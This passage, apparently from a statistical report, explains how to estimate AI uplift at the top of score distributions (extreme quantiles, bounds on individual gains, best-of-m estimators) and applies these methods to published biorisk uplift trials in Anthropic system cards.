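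Someone worried about rare but very capable users might want the effect at the 99th or 99.9th percentile. A 40-person arm can expect 0.4 people above the first and 0.04 above the second. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, classify quantiles by this expected number:

- If the number grows without limit as the trial gets larger, the sample quantile is approximately normal and an ordinary bootstrap works.
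- If the number settles at some fixed value, such as four, the sample quantile is not normal even in a huge trial. Earlier work that Deuber and colleagues summarise recommends a bootstrap that draws fewer people than the trial contains.
- If the number approaches zero, the quantile lies beyond the data, and researchers can only extrapolate.

For the last case, Deuber and colleagues assume that the distribution has a heavy tail, which thins out like a power law. The extreme quantile then follows from a less extreme one:

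Q(1 − p) ≈ Q(1 − t) × (t/p)^γ

Here t is the share of people above the starting quantile, p is the much smaller share above the target quantile, and γ measures how heavy the tail is. In a randomised trial, analysts estimate γ by taking the logarithm of each score above the starting quantile, subtracting the logarithm of that quantile, and averaging the results. They extrapolate to the target quantile separately in each arm and take the difference. Deuber and colleagues add weights for studies without randomisation. In a simulation with 1,000 heavy-tailed observations, ordinary sample quantiles were badly biased once the expected number of observations beyond them fell below one, while extrapolation from the 90th percentile was approximately unbiased.

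Test scores rarely have such tails. A normal distribution's tail is thinner than any power law, and a test with a maximum score has no tail beyond it. In the invented control population, the method would estimate γ at about 0.07 even with unlimited data. Extrapolating from the 90th percentile to the 99.9th would give 62.8 × 100^0.07, or about 87, but the true value is 81. In a real 40-person arm, the estimate of γ would depend on four people and have a standard error of about 50% of its value. One standard error either way would move the extrapolated score to 74 or 102.

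Starting the tail fit closer to the middle of the distribution includes more people, but Deuber and colleagues warn that the tail approximation may then fail. They apply their method to the effect of a college education on wages, which have a long upper tail and no fixed maximum.

Their method also depends on where the scale starts, so adding 50 marks to everyone's score would change the estimated effect. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) removes this dependence and needs weaker conditions, but still assumes a heavy tail. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026) estimates extreme effects for people with particular characteristics. It assumes the tail is equally heavy for everyone in an arm, so that data from the whole arm can be used to make the estimate for a small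 group more stable. Its estimates at the 99th to 99.9th percentiles use 50 tail observations, more than the number of people in one arm of the invented trial.

*Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (2026) combines information from several tail quantiles and aims to avoid restrictive assumptions about the tail. It states that no unified approach yet gives statistically valid inference for effects at extreme quantiles. In an uplift trial with a few dozen people per arm, an estimate at the 99th percentile would mostly reflect the assumed shape of the tail.

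### High scorers and people who were already skilled

Under concentrated gain, the effect at the 90th percentile differs from the average effect on the most able people. Whether someone gains is unrelated to how well they would have done without AI, so the people who would have been in the top tenth without AI gain 2.5 points on average, like everyone else. The 90th percentile rises by 6.0 points, mainly because people from all over the distribution gain 25 points and land near the top.

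To learn how AI affects people who were already skilled, researchers have to measure skill before the trial and compare the arms within each skill group. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, grouped agents into fifths by their customer ratings from before the AI assistant was introduced. The assistant shortened chats significantly in only two groups, by 5.9% in the lowest fifth and 2.3% in the middle fifth. These effects by prior performance do not show how the fastest or slowest chats changed.

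AI access can close most of the average gap between two groups and still leave a large gap at the top of the scale. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, AI access closed 75% of the gap in average performance between people with less and more education. But about 21% of the more educated people with AI access scored between 9.75 and 10, the top category, compared with about 13% of the less educated.

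Subject knowledge may also be the wrong skill to measure. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned 179 university students to study a technical subject either with ChatGPT or with conventional resources. Skill at prompting the model and checking its answers predicted who gained most from AI access, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Students with little of that skill gained little or even did worse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* ran a similar test in cell culture and found no significant evidence that the effect of AI access depended on previous experience with AI models (p = 0.12) or with biology (p = 0.27). As with its test of reasoning ability, it could have detected only large differences.

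Researchers can also make a trial more precise by grouping people by pre-test score and randomising within each group, which keeps the arms balanced. This helps less when estimating effects at the top of the distribution than when estimating the mean effect. Suppose pre-test and final scores have a correlation of 0.7, and researchers randomise separately within the better and worse halves. If AI raises everyone's score by the same amount, this cuts the variance of the difference in means by about 31%, but that of the 90th-percentile effect by only 9%. Fewer than one in five people in the better half reach the top tenth of final scores, so knowing someone's half is a poor guide to whether they will.

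The analysis must account for the grouping. Zhang and Zheng show that, for the simple difference in sample quantiles, a bootstrap that treats people as independently assigned overstates the standard error, so the test misses too many real effects. Their first solution is to resample in a way that reproduces the balanced assignment. Their second is to weight each person by the inverse of the share of their group assigned to the same arm, after which a standard weighted bootstrap is valid. Adding the pre-test to a quantile regression as a predictor instead changes the estimand to the effect at the 90th percentile among people with the same pre-test score.

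### Quantile effects in AI trials

Randomised AI trials published since 2025 appear not to report quantile effects on task scores. The nearest result comes from *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), a non-randomised study of a first-year university economics course with two halves, each worth 50 marks in the final exam. The study compared two years of the course, with 85 students in each. In the second year, students received tutor-checked, AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions for one half of the course. For each quantile, Dang and Nguyen calculated the change in marks between the years in the half with AI materials, minus the change in the other half.

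| Quantile | Estimated effect (marks out of 50) | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | +11.0 | 5.0 to 13.0 |
| 20th percentile | +5.0 | −1.0 to 10.0 |
| 30th percentile and above | close to zero | – |

The average effect was 2.34 marks, and roughly three-quarters of it came from the bottom fifth of students. The top of the distribution did not move, whereas worries about misuse are about gains at the top. Dang and Nguyen warn that the tail estimates depend on small counts. In a group of 85, only eight or nine students score below the 10th percentile. Every figure in the table is a whole mark, as expected for quantiles of exam marks.

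The lack of randomisation is a bigger weakness. The two years had different students, and the method assumes that without the AI materials, marks in both halves would have changed by the same amount. The average mark rose by only 0.73 in the half with AI materials and fell by 1.61 in the other. Dang and Nguyen could not exclude the possibility that students moved revision time from one half to the other.

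*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports quantile effects from the 10th to the 90th percentile in two studies with treatment and control participants, but its outcome is an attitude, namely how close distant policy risks felt. Participants used an AI system that made those risks feel more personal. The effects were generally concentrated in the lower quantiles, so fewer people felt the issue had very little to do with their own lives.

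Among uplift trials, Zhang and colleagues report means and an odds ratio, and the laboratory trial mostly reports pass rates.

Gupta and colleagues compared average grades and tested the difference with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to rank higher than those in the other. Their data would suit a quantile analysis better than most, because each plan's score is an average over several graders, which should make ties less of a problem than with single grades. The groups with AI access from the start had 35 to 49 people in each domain, which is enough for a finite upper limit on the 90th percentile but not on the 95th.

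## How many participants AI access helped individually

To count the participants who gained from AI access, researchers would need each person's score both with and without it, and a two-arm trial records only one. The trial shows how scores are distributed in each condition, but not which scores in the two distributions belong to the same person. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) points out that even random assignment does not supply this link. A larger trial would not supply it either, so a quantile effect of 2.5 points at every level does not mean that everyone gained 2.5 points.

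Four invented people show the problem:

| Person | Score without AI | Score with AI | Individual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 0 |

From lowest to highest, the scores are 40, 50, 60 and 70 without AI and 50, 60, 70 and 80 with it. The quantile treatment effect is therefore 10 points at every quantile, although three people gained nothing and the fourth rose from 40 to 80. The two lists would be the same if each person had gained 10 points.

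Analysts can infer individual gains from quantile effects by assuming that everyone has the same rank with and without AI. The effect at the 90th percentile is then the gain of the person at that rank. But it equals the 90th percentile of individual gains only if higher-ranked people also gain more. Suppose AI access raised scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70 to 60, 65, 70 and 75. Nobody's rank would change, but the effect at the top would be 5 points, while the lowest scorer would have the largest gain, 20 points. Under concentrated gain, ranks do change, and the effect at the 95th percentile is 9.6 points, while the 95th percentile of individual gains is 25 points.

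### Bounds on the share helped

With a pass/fail result, AI access helps the people who succeed with it and would have failed without it. It hinders those who fail with it and would have succeeded without it. Everyone else gets the same result either way. The AI arm's success rate, p₁, is the share helped plus the share who succeed either way. The control arm's rate, p₀, is the share hindered plus the share who succeed either way. Subtracting one from the other gives

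share helped − share hindered = p₁ − p₀

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) uses the same relationship to get the probability of harm from the probability of benefit. The share hindered cannot be negative, so the share helped is at least p₁ − p₀. It is also at most p₁, because everyone helped succeeds with AI, and at most 1 − p₀, because everyone helped fails without it:

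max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Under concentrated gain, with success rates of 3.2% with AI and 0.135% without, the share of people helped is between 3.1% and 3.2%. The range is narrow because so few people succeed without AI that it could hinder hardly anyone. The range is much wider when success is common. In the cell-culture task of the 153-person trial, where the success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, AI access could have helped between 13.5% and 44.7% of participants. At the upper end, it would also have hindered 31.2%. These figures treat the observed rates as exact. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level widens the range for the share helped to between zero and about 56%.

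The width of this range matters because people outside a trial can choose whether to use AI. If the people AI hinders work without it, the overall success rate is p₀ plus the share helped, which could be anywhere from 68.8% to 100% in this example.

Further assumptions narrow the range. If AI access never turns a success into a failure, the share helped is exactly p₁ − p₀. This assumption is doubtful when models give bad advice, as they did to some people attempting molecular cloning in the same trial. The share is at most p₁(1 − p₀), or 30.8% for cell culture, under the weaker assumption that people who would succeed without AI are at least as likely as others to succeed with it. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as strong and untestable, and says people often misunderstand this about randomised trials.

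### Bounds from full scores

The same reasoning works at every possible cut-off. If 60% of people would score 50 or less without AI and only 52% would with it, at least 8% must move from below that line to above it. The best lower bound on the share who gain anything is therefore the largest gap between the two distribution curves. For gains of more than d points, it is

share gaining more than d ≥ the largest value of F₀(b) − F₁(b + d) over all scores b

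*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) corrects an earlier version of these bounds, making them as tight as possible. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) adds a margin of error that depends only on the sample size and holds however people's two scores are related.

Even with unlimited data, these bounds can be very wide. Under even gain, where everyone gains, the largest gap between the curves is 10 percentage points, so the data would show only that at least 10% of people gained. Under concentrated gain, where 10% of people gain, the lower bound is 7.9%. The upper bound is 100% in both cases. Bounds on larger gains are a little more informative. The curves show that at least 1.1% of people gained more than 10 points under concentrated gain, but they don't show whether anyone gained that much under even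 gain.

### Randomisation inference for individual gains

Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, developed a way to put a confidence limit on the number of participants who gained. It extends the shuffling test and relies only on the random assignment, so it is exact in small trials. For a trial with 40 people per arm, it works as follows:

1. Choose a size of gain, d, and a number of people, j. The null hypothesis is that at most j of the 80 participants have an individual gain above d.
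2. Find the pattern of gains that makes this hypothesis hardest to reject. Assume that the j highest scorers in the AI arm had unlimited gains, so that without AI they would have come last. Assume that everyone else in that arm gained exactly d, and subtract d from their scores.
3. Rank all 80 adjusted scores and test whether the AI arm still ranks higher than random assignment would explain.
4. Start with j = 0 and increase it until the test no longer rejects the hypothesis. That value of j is the lower confidence limit on the number of people who gained more than d.

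Suppose the researchers decided beforehand to count how many of the five highest scores belong to the AI arm. The eight highest scores all come from the AI arm, and the ninth comes from the control arm. To test whether at most three people gained, the analyst moves the top three scores to the bottom. The AI arm still has all of the top five, which would happen by chance with probability 0.027, the same as Fisher's p-value for five successes against none. Moving a fourth score brings a control participant into the top five, and the p-value rises to 0.18. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that at least four participants gained.

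The result is a one-sided interval, from four to 80. Repeating the procedure for other values of d requires no correction for multiple tests, because all the limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The limits apply only to the people in the trial. Under concentrated gain, only about a quarter of trials would show, using this top-five test, that at least one person gained.

Step 3 can use any statistic that rewards higher ranks. The common Wilcoxon statistic adds up the ranks in the AI arm, but it usually has little power after step 2 has moved the best scorers to the bottom. Caughey and colleagues prefer the Stephenson statistic, which is the number of possible groups of s participants whose highest scorer is in the AI arm. They suggest s = 10, because much larger values make the test too sensitive to outliers. In their simulations with 120 participants, this statistic could detect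 that some people gained even when the average effect was negative. *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies* (Su and Li, 2022) cites earlier work showing that the Stephenson statistic suits treatments with a large effect on a small fraction of people. The paper also extends the method to trials that randomise within groups, such as people with similar pre-test scores.

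The lower limits can be far below the true values. Caughey and colleagues simulated 120 people who all gained two standard deviations, eight times the even gain in the invented trial, and the method gave no finite lower limit for the 70 smallest gains. They also compared 20 shoe workers exposed to benzene with 20 similar unexposed people, as if exposure had been randomly assigned. The exposed workers had so much more chromosome damage that a t-test gave a p-value of about one in a billion. But the method could show with 90% confidence only that benzene harms at least 15 of the 40 people. It could never have shown more than 20, because in the worst case everyone with a large effect is in the exposed group.

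### Improvements since 2024

Random assignment makes that worst case unlikely, and *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (Chen and Li, 2024) describes two ways to use this. The first is to calculate the original limit for people in the AI arm, swap the arms to get a limit for how many control participants would have gained, and add the two limits. The second is to treat the AI arm as a random sample of all participants and calculate how many people must have gained overall for so many of them to be in that arm.

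Chen and Li tested both changes on a trial of a training course with 233 teachers. At 90% confidence, the original method showed that at least 37.8% of the teachers benefited. Treating the trained teachers as a random sample raised this lower limit to 46.4%, and adding the limits for the two arms raised it to 52.4%.

Neither improvement helps in the 80-person example. Adding two limits requires 97.5% confidence in each. The p-value of 0.027 is above the resulting cutoff of 0.025, so the limit for the AI arm falls from four to zero. That limit would be three if the researchers had chosen to count the top six scores instead of the top five. Treating the AI arm as a random sample leaves the limit at four. If exactly four people gained, the chance that all four landed in the AI arm is about 6%, which is too high to rule out a total of four.

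Adding the limits also works poorly when the gain is concentrated in a few participants. Evidence about control participants comes from low scores that are common in the control arm but rare in the AI arm, and a large gain for one person in ten removes few low scores. Chen and Li found something similar when they tripled the spread of the trained teachers' scores. Adding the limits then showed that at least 54 teachers benefited, while the random-sample approach showed at least 70.

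The result can depend heavily on the statistic, as the choice between the top five and the top six shows. Trying several statistics and reporting the best would produce too many false positives. To avoid this, Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, put several statistics on a common scale, take the largest, and compare it with the largest values that random assignment would produce. In the teacher trial, the test based on an unlucky choice of statistic suggested that only a small minority benefited, while the combined test suggested that about half did.

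Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, replaced the rank sum with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two arms' distribution curves. This gap also determines the best lower bound on the share who gain, so in large trials their lower limits are at least as high as the best bounds that the two distributions alone allow. They applied the method to an experiment that randomly assigned people to vocabulary or mathematics training. The Stephenson statistic gave 90% confidence that, among 1,100 participants, vocabulary training raised the vocabulary scores of at least a tenth by a point or more. Du and Li's method increased that minimum share to a fifth, and adjusting for pre-test scores and sex increased it to three-tenths. The adjustment subtracts the same prediction from both of a person's potential scores,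 so it reduces the spread of scores without changing anyone's gain.

In small trials, the allowance for chance is too large for the method to be useful. Du and Li's formula subtracts this allowance from the observed gap between the curves. With 40 people per arm and 95% confidence, the allowance is 25 percentage points, so the gap must be at least 27.5 points to show that even one person in the AI arm gained. The eight top scores in the example create a gap of only 20 points. Under concentrated gain, the true gap is 7.9 points, and the trial would need about 480 people per arm just to bring the allowance down to that size.

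### Testing each person twice

Testing everyone first without AI and then with it gives two scores per person, but the difference between them also includes the effects of practice and day-to-day variation. Suppose people gain 2.5 points from AI access and 5 points from having taken a similar test before. The second score would be 7.5 points higher, three times the gain from AI.

In a crossover trial, half the participants use AI on their first attempt and the other half use it on their second. If AI adds 2.5 points to everyone's score and practice adds 5 points to second attempts, the first group would score 2.5 points lower with AI than without it, and the second group would score 7.5 points higher. Averaging the two differences gives the correct mean gain of 2.5, but a count of individuals would wrongly show that AI harmed everyone in the first group and helped everyone in the second.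 Analysts can estimate the average practice effect by comparing the two groups and subtract it, but the count could still be wrong because some people learn more from a first attempt than others.

Randomizing the order of the conditions also does not remove carry-over. Someone who uses AI first may remember what it taught them, which raises their later score without AI and makes their gain look smaller. This is a particular problem for laboratory tasks, because someone who has learned to keep cells alive is no longer a novice on the second attempt. Using two different tasks reduces carry-over, but then the difference between a person's two scores also depends on which task suits them better.

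Even without practice or carry-over effects, the difference between a person's two scores does not measure their gain exactly. If repeated scores have a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 10, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Under even gain, about 35% of people would score lower with AI although everyone gained. Under concentrated gain, about 10% of people would score at least 15 points higher with AI, and more than nine in ten of them would really have gained 25 points. A crossover trial is therefore better at finding a few people with large gains than at counting everyone who gained a little.

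*Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* similarly finds that observing the same people repeatedly can make the bounds on individual effects much tighter, but only with further assumptions about how their outcomes relate over time.

Researchers can check part of this by adding a group that takes both tests without AI. If 10% of participants who switch to AI improve by at least 15 points, compared with 1% of the group without AI, practice and day-to-day variation are unlikely to explain the difference. But everyone who switches already has experience with the task, so their gains may differ from those of people who have AI access from the start.

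## Best-performer statistics

Best-performer statistics use only the top scores in each arm. The sample maximum and the mean of the top k scores describe the people who happened to enrol, though the mean depends less on any one person. Best of m, the expected highest score among m people, describes a group of the size the researchers are worried about.

### Why the maximum needs a group size

Let F(x) be the probability that one person scores x or less. If n people work independently, their highest score is at or below x only when all n scores are, so

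P(maximum ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

Setting this probability to one half gives the median top score. In the invented control population, it is 71.2 for a group of 40, 73.8 for 80 and 82.0 for 1,000. Doubling the group from 40 to 80 people raises the median top score by 2.6 points, slightly more than the even gain from AI access. If a trial put 80 people in the AI arm and 40 in the control arm, the best performer would be in the AI arm two times in three even if AI access had no effect.

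A larger trial estimates the same mean or 90th percentile more precisely, but its maximum tends to be higher. The mean of the top k also rises with group size if k stays fixed. For example, the top five average 65.9 in a group of 40 and 69.2 in a group of 80. Averaging a fixed fraction of the group largely solves this, since the top ten of 80 average 66.2, close to the average for the top five of 40.

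Group size also matters when the group consists of versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the highest score any saved version of the model achieved on its automated biology tests. This is a cautious choice, but the more versions Anthropic tests, the higher that score will tend to be.

Extreme-value theory describes how the maximum behaves as the group grows. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett found in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved in 1943, that if a shifted and rescaled maximum settles into any stable distribution, it must have the form

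G(x) = exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)]

The number ξ depends on the upper tail of the scores:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and each doubling of the group eventually multiplies the top score by about 2^ξ. This is the case that the extrapolation methods for extreme quantiles assume.
- If ξ is zero, as for normal scores, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). Each doubling adds about 0.69/√(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is 2.6 points for a group of 40 and 1.9 points for a group of 1,000.
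- If ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit, and the best scores crowd together just below it.

An arm of 40 has too few top scores to estimate ξ well, but the theory shows why applying an observed maximum to a larger group requires both a group size and an assumption about the tail.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

A bootstrap resample of a 40-person arm misses the top scorer with probability (39/40)⁴⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of resamples have the same maximum as the original data. In about 87%, the maximum is either the highest or the second-highest original score. If scores were continuous, real repetitions of the trial would rarely produce the same top score twice. A larger arm does not fix this mismatch, because the share of resamples that repeat the original maximum approaches 63%, not zero, as the arm grows.

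Drawing fewer people than the arm contains can work in large samples, but the required rescaling depends on the tail of the distribution. It is simpler to estimate the best performance in a group of that smaller size.

### Estimating best of m

Each possible group of m people from the n in an arm has a highest score. The average of these highest scores is an unbiased estimate of best of m.

There is no need to list all the groups. Sort the scores so that X₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest. That person is the best in a group only if the other m − 1 members come from the i − 1 people below. C(i − 1, m − 1) groups meet this condition, out of C(n, m) in total, so the estimate is

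Σ X₍ᵢ₎ × C(i − 1, m − 1) / C(n, m), summed from i = m to i = n

Suppose five people score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and m is 2. Of the ten possible pairs, the person with 80 is the best in four, the person with 70 in three, the person with 60 in two and the person with 50 in one. The estimate is (4 × 80 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 50)/10, or 70.

With m = 1 the formula gives the mean, and with m = n it gives the maximum. These are the true values in the invented populations:

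| m | Control | Even gain | Concentrated gain | AI effect under concentrated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 64.1 | 67.8 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 79.6 | 10.9 |
| 40 | 71.6 | 74.1 | 84.7 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 90.2 | 15.1 |

Under even gain, the effect is 2.5 points at every group size m. Under concentrated gain, the effect keeps growing as m increases, because a larger group is more likely to include several people who gained 25 points.

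Best of 10 is a reasonable compromise for an arm of 40. The top score receives a quarter of the weight, and the top five together receive 78%. Under concentrated gain, the effect of 8.5 points has a standard error of about 5.4, so a one-sided 5% test would detect it nearly half the time, compared with 26% for the mean. Under even gain, the power is about 16%, compared with 30% for the mean. These power estimates rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for a statistic that depends so heavily on a few people.

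Raising m makes the estimate more fragile, because the top score's weight is m/n. In an arm of 40, one person's score carries half the total weight at m = 20. Above m = 40 the formula does not work, because the arm contains no groups that large, and no unbiased estimate exists without assumptions about the tail.

### One success among m people

For a pass/fail task, the matching quantity is the probability that at least one of m people succeeds. All m fail with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so

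P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With m = 100 and a cut-off of 80, the probability that at least one person succeeds is 13% in the control population, 26% under even gain and 96% under concentrated gain. These figures depend heavily on m. If 3,000 people tried, the control probability would already be about 98%, so AI access could barely raise it. Concentrated gain would still raise the expected number of successes from 4 to 96, so the expected number is the better measure when many people might try and each success does further harm.

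When m is larger than the arm, this formula still produces an answer, and the answer can look much more certain than it is. Suppose that nobody in an arm of 40 succeeds. The observed rate of zero implies that 100 people would also have no chance of success. But the 95% upper limit on p is 7.2%, and at that rate the chance of at least one success among 100 people is 99.9%. The trial has excluded almost nothing. In general, after n failures in n attempts, the upper limit on the chance of a success among m people is

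1 − 0.05^(m/n)

Whatever the size of the trial, a group in which everyone fails is compatible with a 95% chance that the next group of the same size would include a success.

The formula also assumes that people succeed or fail independently. Differences in ability don't violate this assumption if the m people are drawn at random, but shared causes of failure do. For example, people who use the same AI model may all receive the same bad advice. Suppose the model's advice has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that makes everyone fail, and each person otherwise has a 6.4% chance of success. The average success rate is still 3.2%, but the chance of at least one success among 100 people falls from 96% to 50%.

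Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 shows some sign of such dependence. All five teams in a planning exercise settled on the same broad class of biological agent. A shared flaw is less reassuring if people can learn from each other, because one person who found a way round it could tell the rest.

Another condition is that someone must act on the best attempt. If 100 people each carry out their own plan, nobody has to know in advance which plan is best. One group with 100 plans and the resources to try only one has to choose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 raises this point about a set of difficult biology questions that the models answered without human participants:

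| Model | Mean score | Mean of the best scores in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Taking the best attempt at each question nearly doubled the scores. Anthropic considered the mean more faithful, because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is good for one user who cannot test the answers, but weak for many users or for a user with a laboratory.

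The best result can also be less informative about differences between models. On a task in which models designed biological sequences, Anthropic used to report only the best design but later found that the median design distinguished its most recent models more clearly.

### What random assignment can prove about top scores

Suppose the best performer in the 80-person trial belongs to the AI arm. If AI access changed nobody's score, that person would have come first in either arm and had a 40 in 80 chance of being assigned to the AI arm, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5. If the top k performers are all in the AI arm, the p-value is the same as in Fisher's test with k successes against none. A top-five test therefore reaches significance at the 5% level only if all five are in the AI arm (p = 0.027). Under concentrated gain, it does so in about a quarter of trials, compared with 1% for Fisher's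 test at the fixed cut-off of 80. The top-five test does better because it always has five "successes", wherever the scores fall. Researchers must choose k in advance.

If AI access has no effect, the larger arm is still more likely to contain the best performer. With 12 people in the AI arm and six in the control arm, the best performer has a two-in-three chance of being in the AI arm. The top five would all be there 9% of the time, so a test at the 5% level requires all of the top six to be in the AI arm.

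The size of the gap between the top score and the rest does not affect these p-values. If the best person in the AI arm scores 90 and nobody else scores above 72, the p-value for the top score is 0.5, the same as if that person had scored 73. It depends only on the chance that random assignment would put that person in the AI arm, which is one half.

To use the gap as evidence, the analyst has to model how often someone would score 90 without AI. If control scores are normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, at least one person in an arm of 40 would reach 90 only 0.13% of the time, so the gap would be very strong evidence. If they instead follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same mean and standard deviation, the probability is 9% because the tails are heavier. Forty control scores give very little information about which model is right that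 far above the mean. Pooling control participants from earlier trials could help, provided the task, time limit and recruitment were the same.

Anthropic draws a conclusion from top performers in another exercise for Mythos 5, on protecting crops. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, and Anthropic says this suggests that access to the model cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. If the two kinds of pair were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's explanation, but six pairs are too few to distinguish equal ability from a moderate advantage for either side. All six pairs had the model, so the exercise also does not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been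 without it.

### Anthropic's planning and protocol trials

Anthropic has run several trials in which people write a plan or a laboratory protocol and experts grade it. The published results include both mean scores and statements about the best plan or about whether anyone succeeded.

To evaluate Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

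| Group | Mean score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The difference of 38 percentage points for Opus 4 is large even for such small groups. It is about six standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations, and about two if they are standard errors. The ratio is harder to interpret because, with a control mean of 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. The trial therefore could not have shown the fivefold uplift that Anthropic had set as a sign of significant additional risk.

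All participants made critical failures, so the share of plans without one was zero in every group, although mean scores differed by a factor of 2.5. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), an account of this work for general readers, adds that plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures. Planning ability improved well before anyone produced a plan that experts would pass. The same account describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for AI access to help.

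The later trials asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would make the whole procedure fail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, people with that model had a mean score of 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's. They made 5.8 critical failures on average, compared with 8.36 for people who used Opus 4 in an earlier trial. The groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and its control group scored higher than the earlier trial's, so Anthropic compared each AI group with its own control group. The ratio for Opus 4 was 1.82, so the two models differed much less on this measure than in raw scores.

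The card for Mythos Preview gives the group sizes for the Opus 4.5 trial, ten people with the model and 11 without. It also puts the mean number of critical failures at 5.6 instead of 5.8. The new trial had four groups:

| Group | Size | Mean critical failures (of 18) | Fewest critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 | 2 |
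| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | 3 |

The mean number of failures fell by more than two between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the best protocol was no better. A reader who saw only one of these results could have missed the improvement or assumed that it extended to the best protocol. No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures.

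Best of m allows a fairer comparison between groups of different sizes. To compare the 12 people who used Mythos Preview with the six in the control group, an analyst would average the best result over all 924 ways of choosing six of the 12. Half of those choices leave out the protocol with two failures, so the best of six would average about 2.5 to 3 failures, depending on whether both people with fewer than four failures used Mythos Preview. The published summary does not include the individual control results needed to complete the comparison.

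Anthropic's standard also changed between the two trials. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had decided in advance that a mean below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal, but noted that it might revise this figure. The Mythos Preview result of 4.3 would have met that standard, but by then Anthropic required a mean below 1.8.

A second Mythos Preview trial used a best-performer criterion. Ten biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if at least one plan was both substantially better because of the model and credible enough to carry out, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. The graders found no such plan.

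For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested five teams of three instead of individuals. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of AI models. Anthropic describes no control teams. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. A separate chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but doesn't give mean scores. If the chemists were randomly assigned, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 120, which requires all seven chemists with the model to outscore all three without it.

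The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its results for an exercise with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. A team with expertise in the subject wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The typical benefit had again increased, while the best plan remained far from workable. The finding about the best report is stronger if graders have assessed many reports, because the maximum score tends to rise with the number of reports.

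### What "no plan succeeded" supports

A result of zero successes puts an upper limit on the success rate, and with groups this small the limit is high:

| Group with no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate were 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 teams (Mythos 5 scenarios) | 45% | 59% |
| 8 people (smallest possible group, Opus 4 planning) | 31% | 43% |
| 10 people (Mythos Preview scenarios) | 26% | 35% |
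| 12 people (Mythos Preview protocols) | 22% | 28% |

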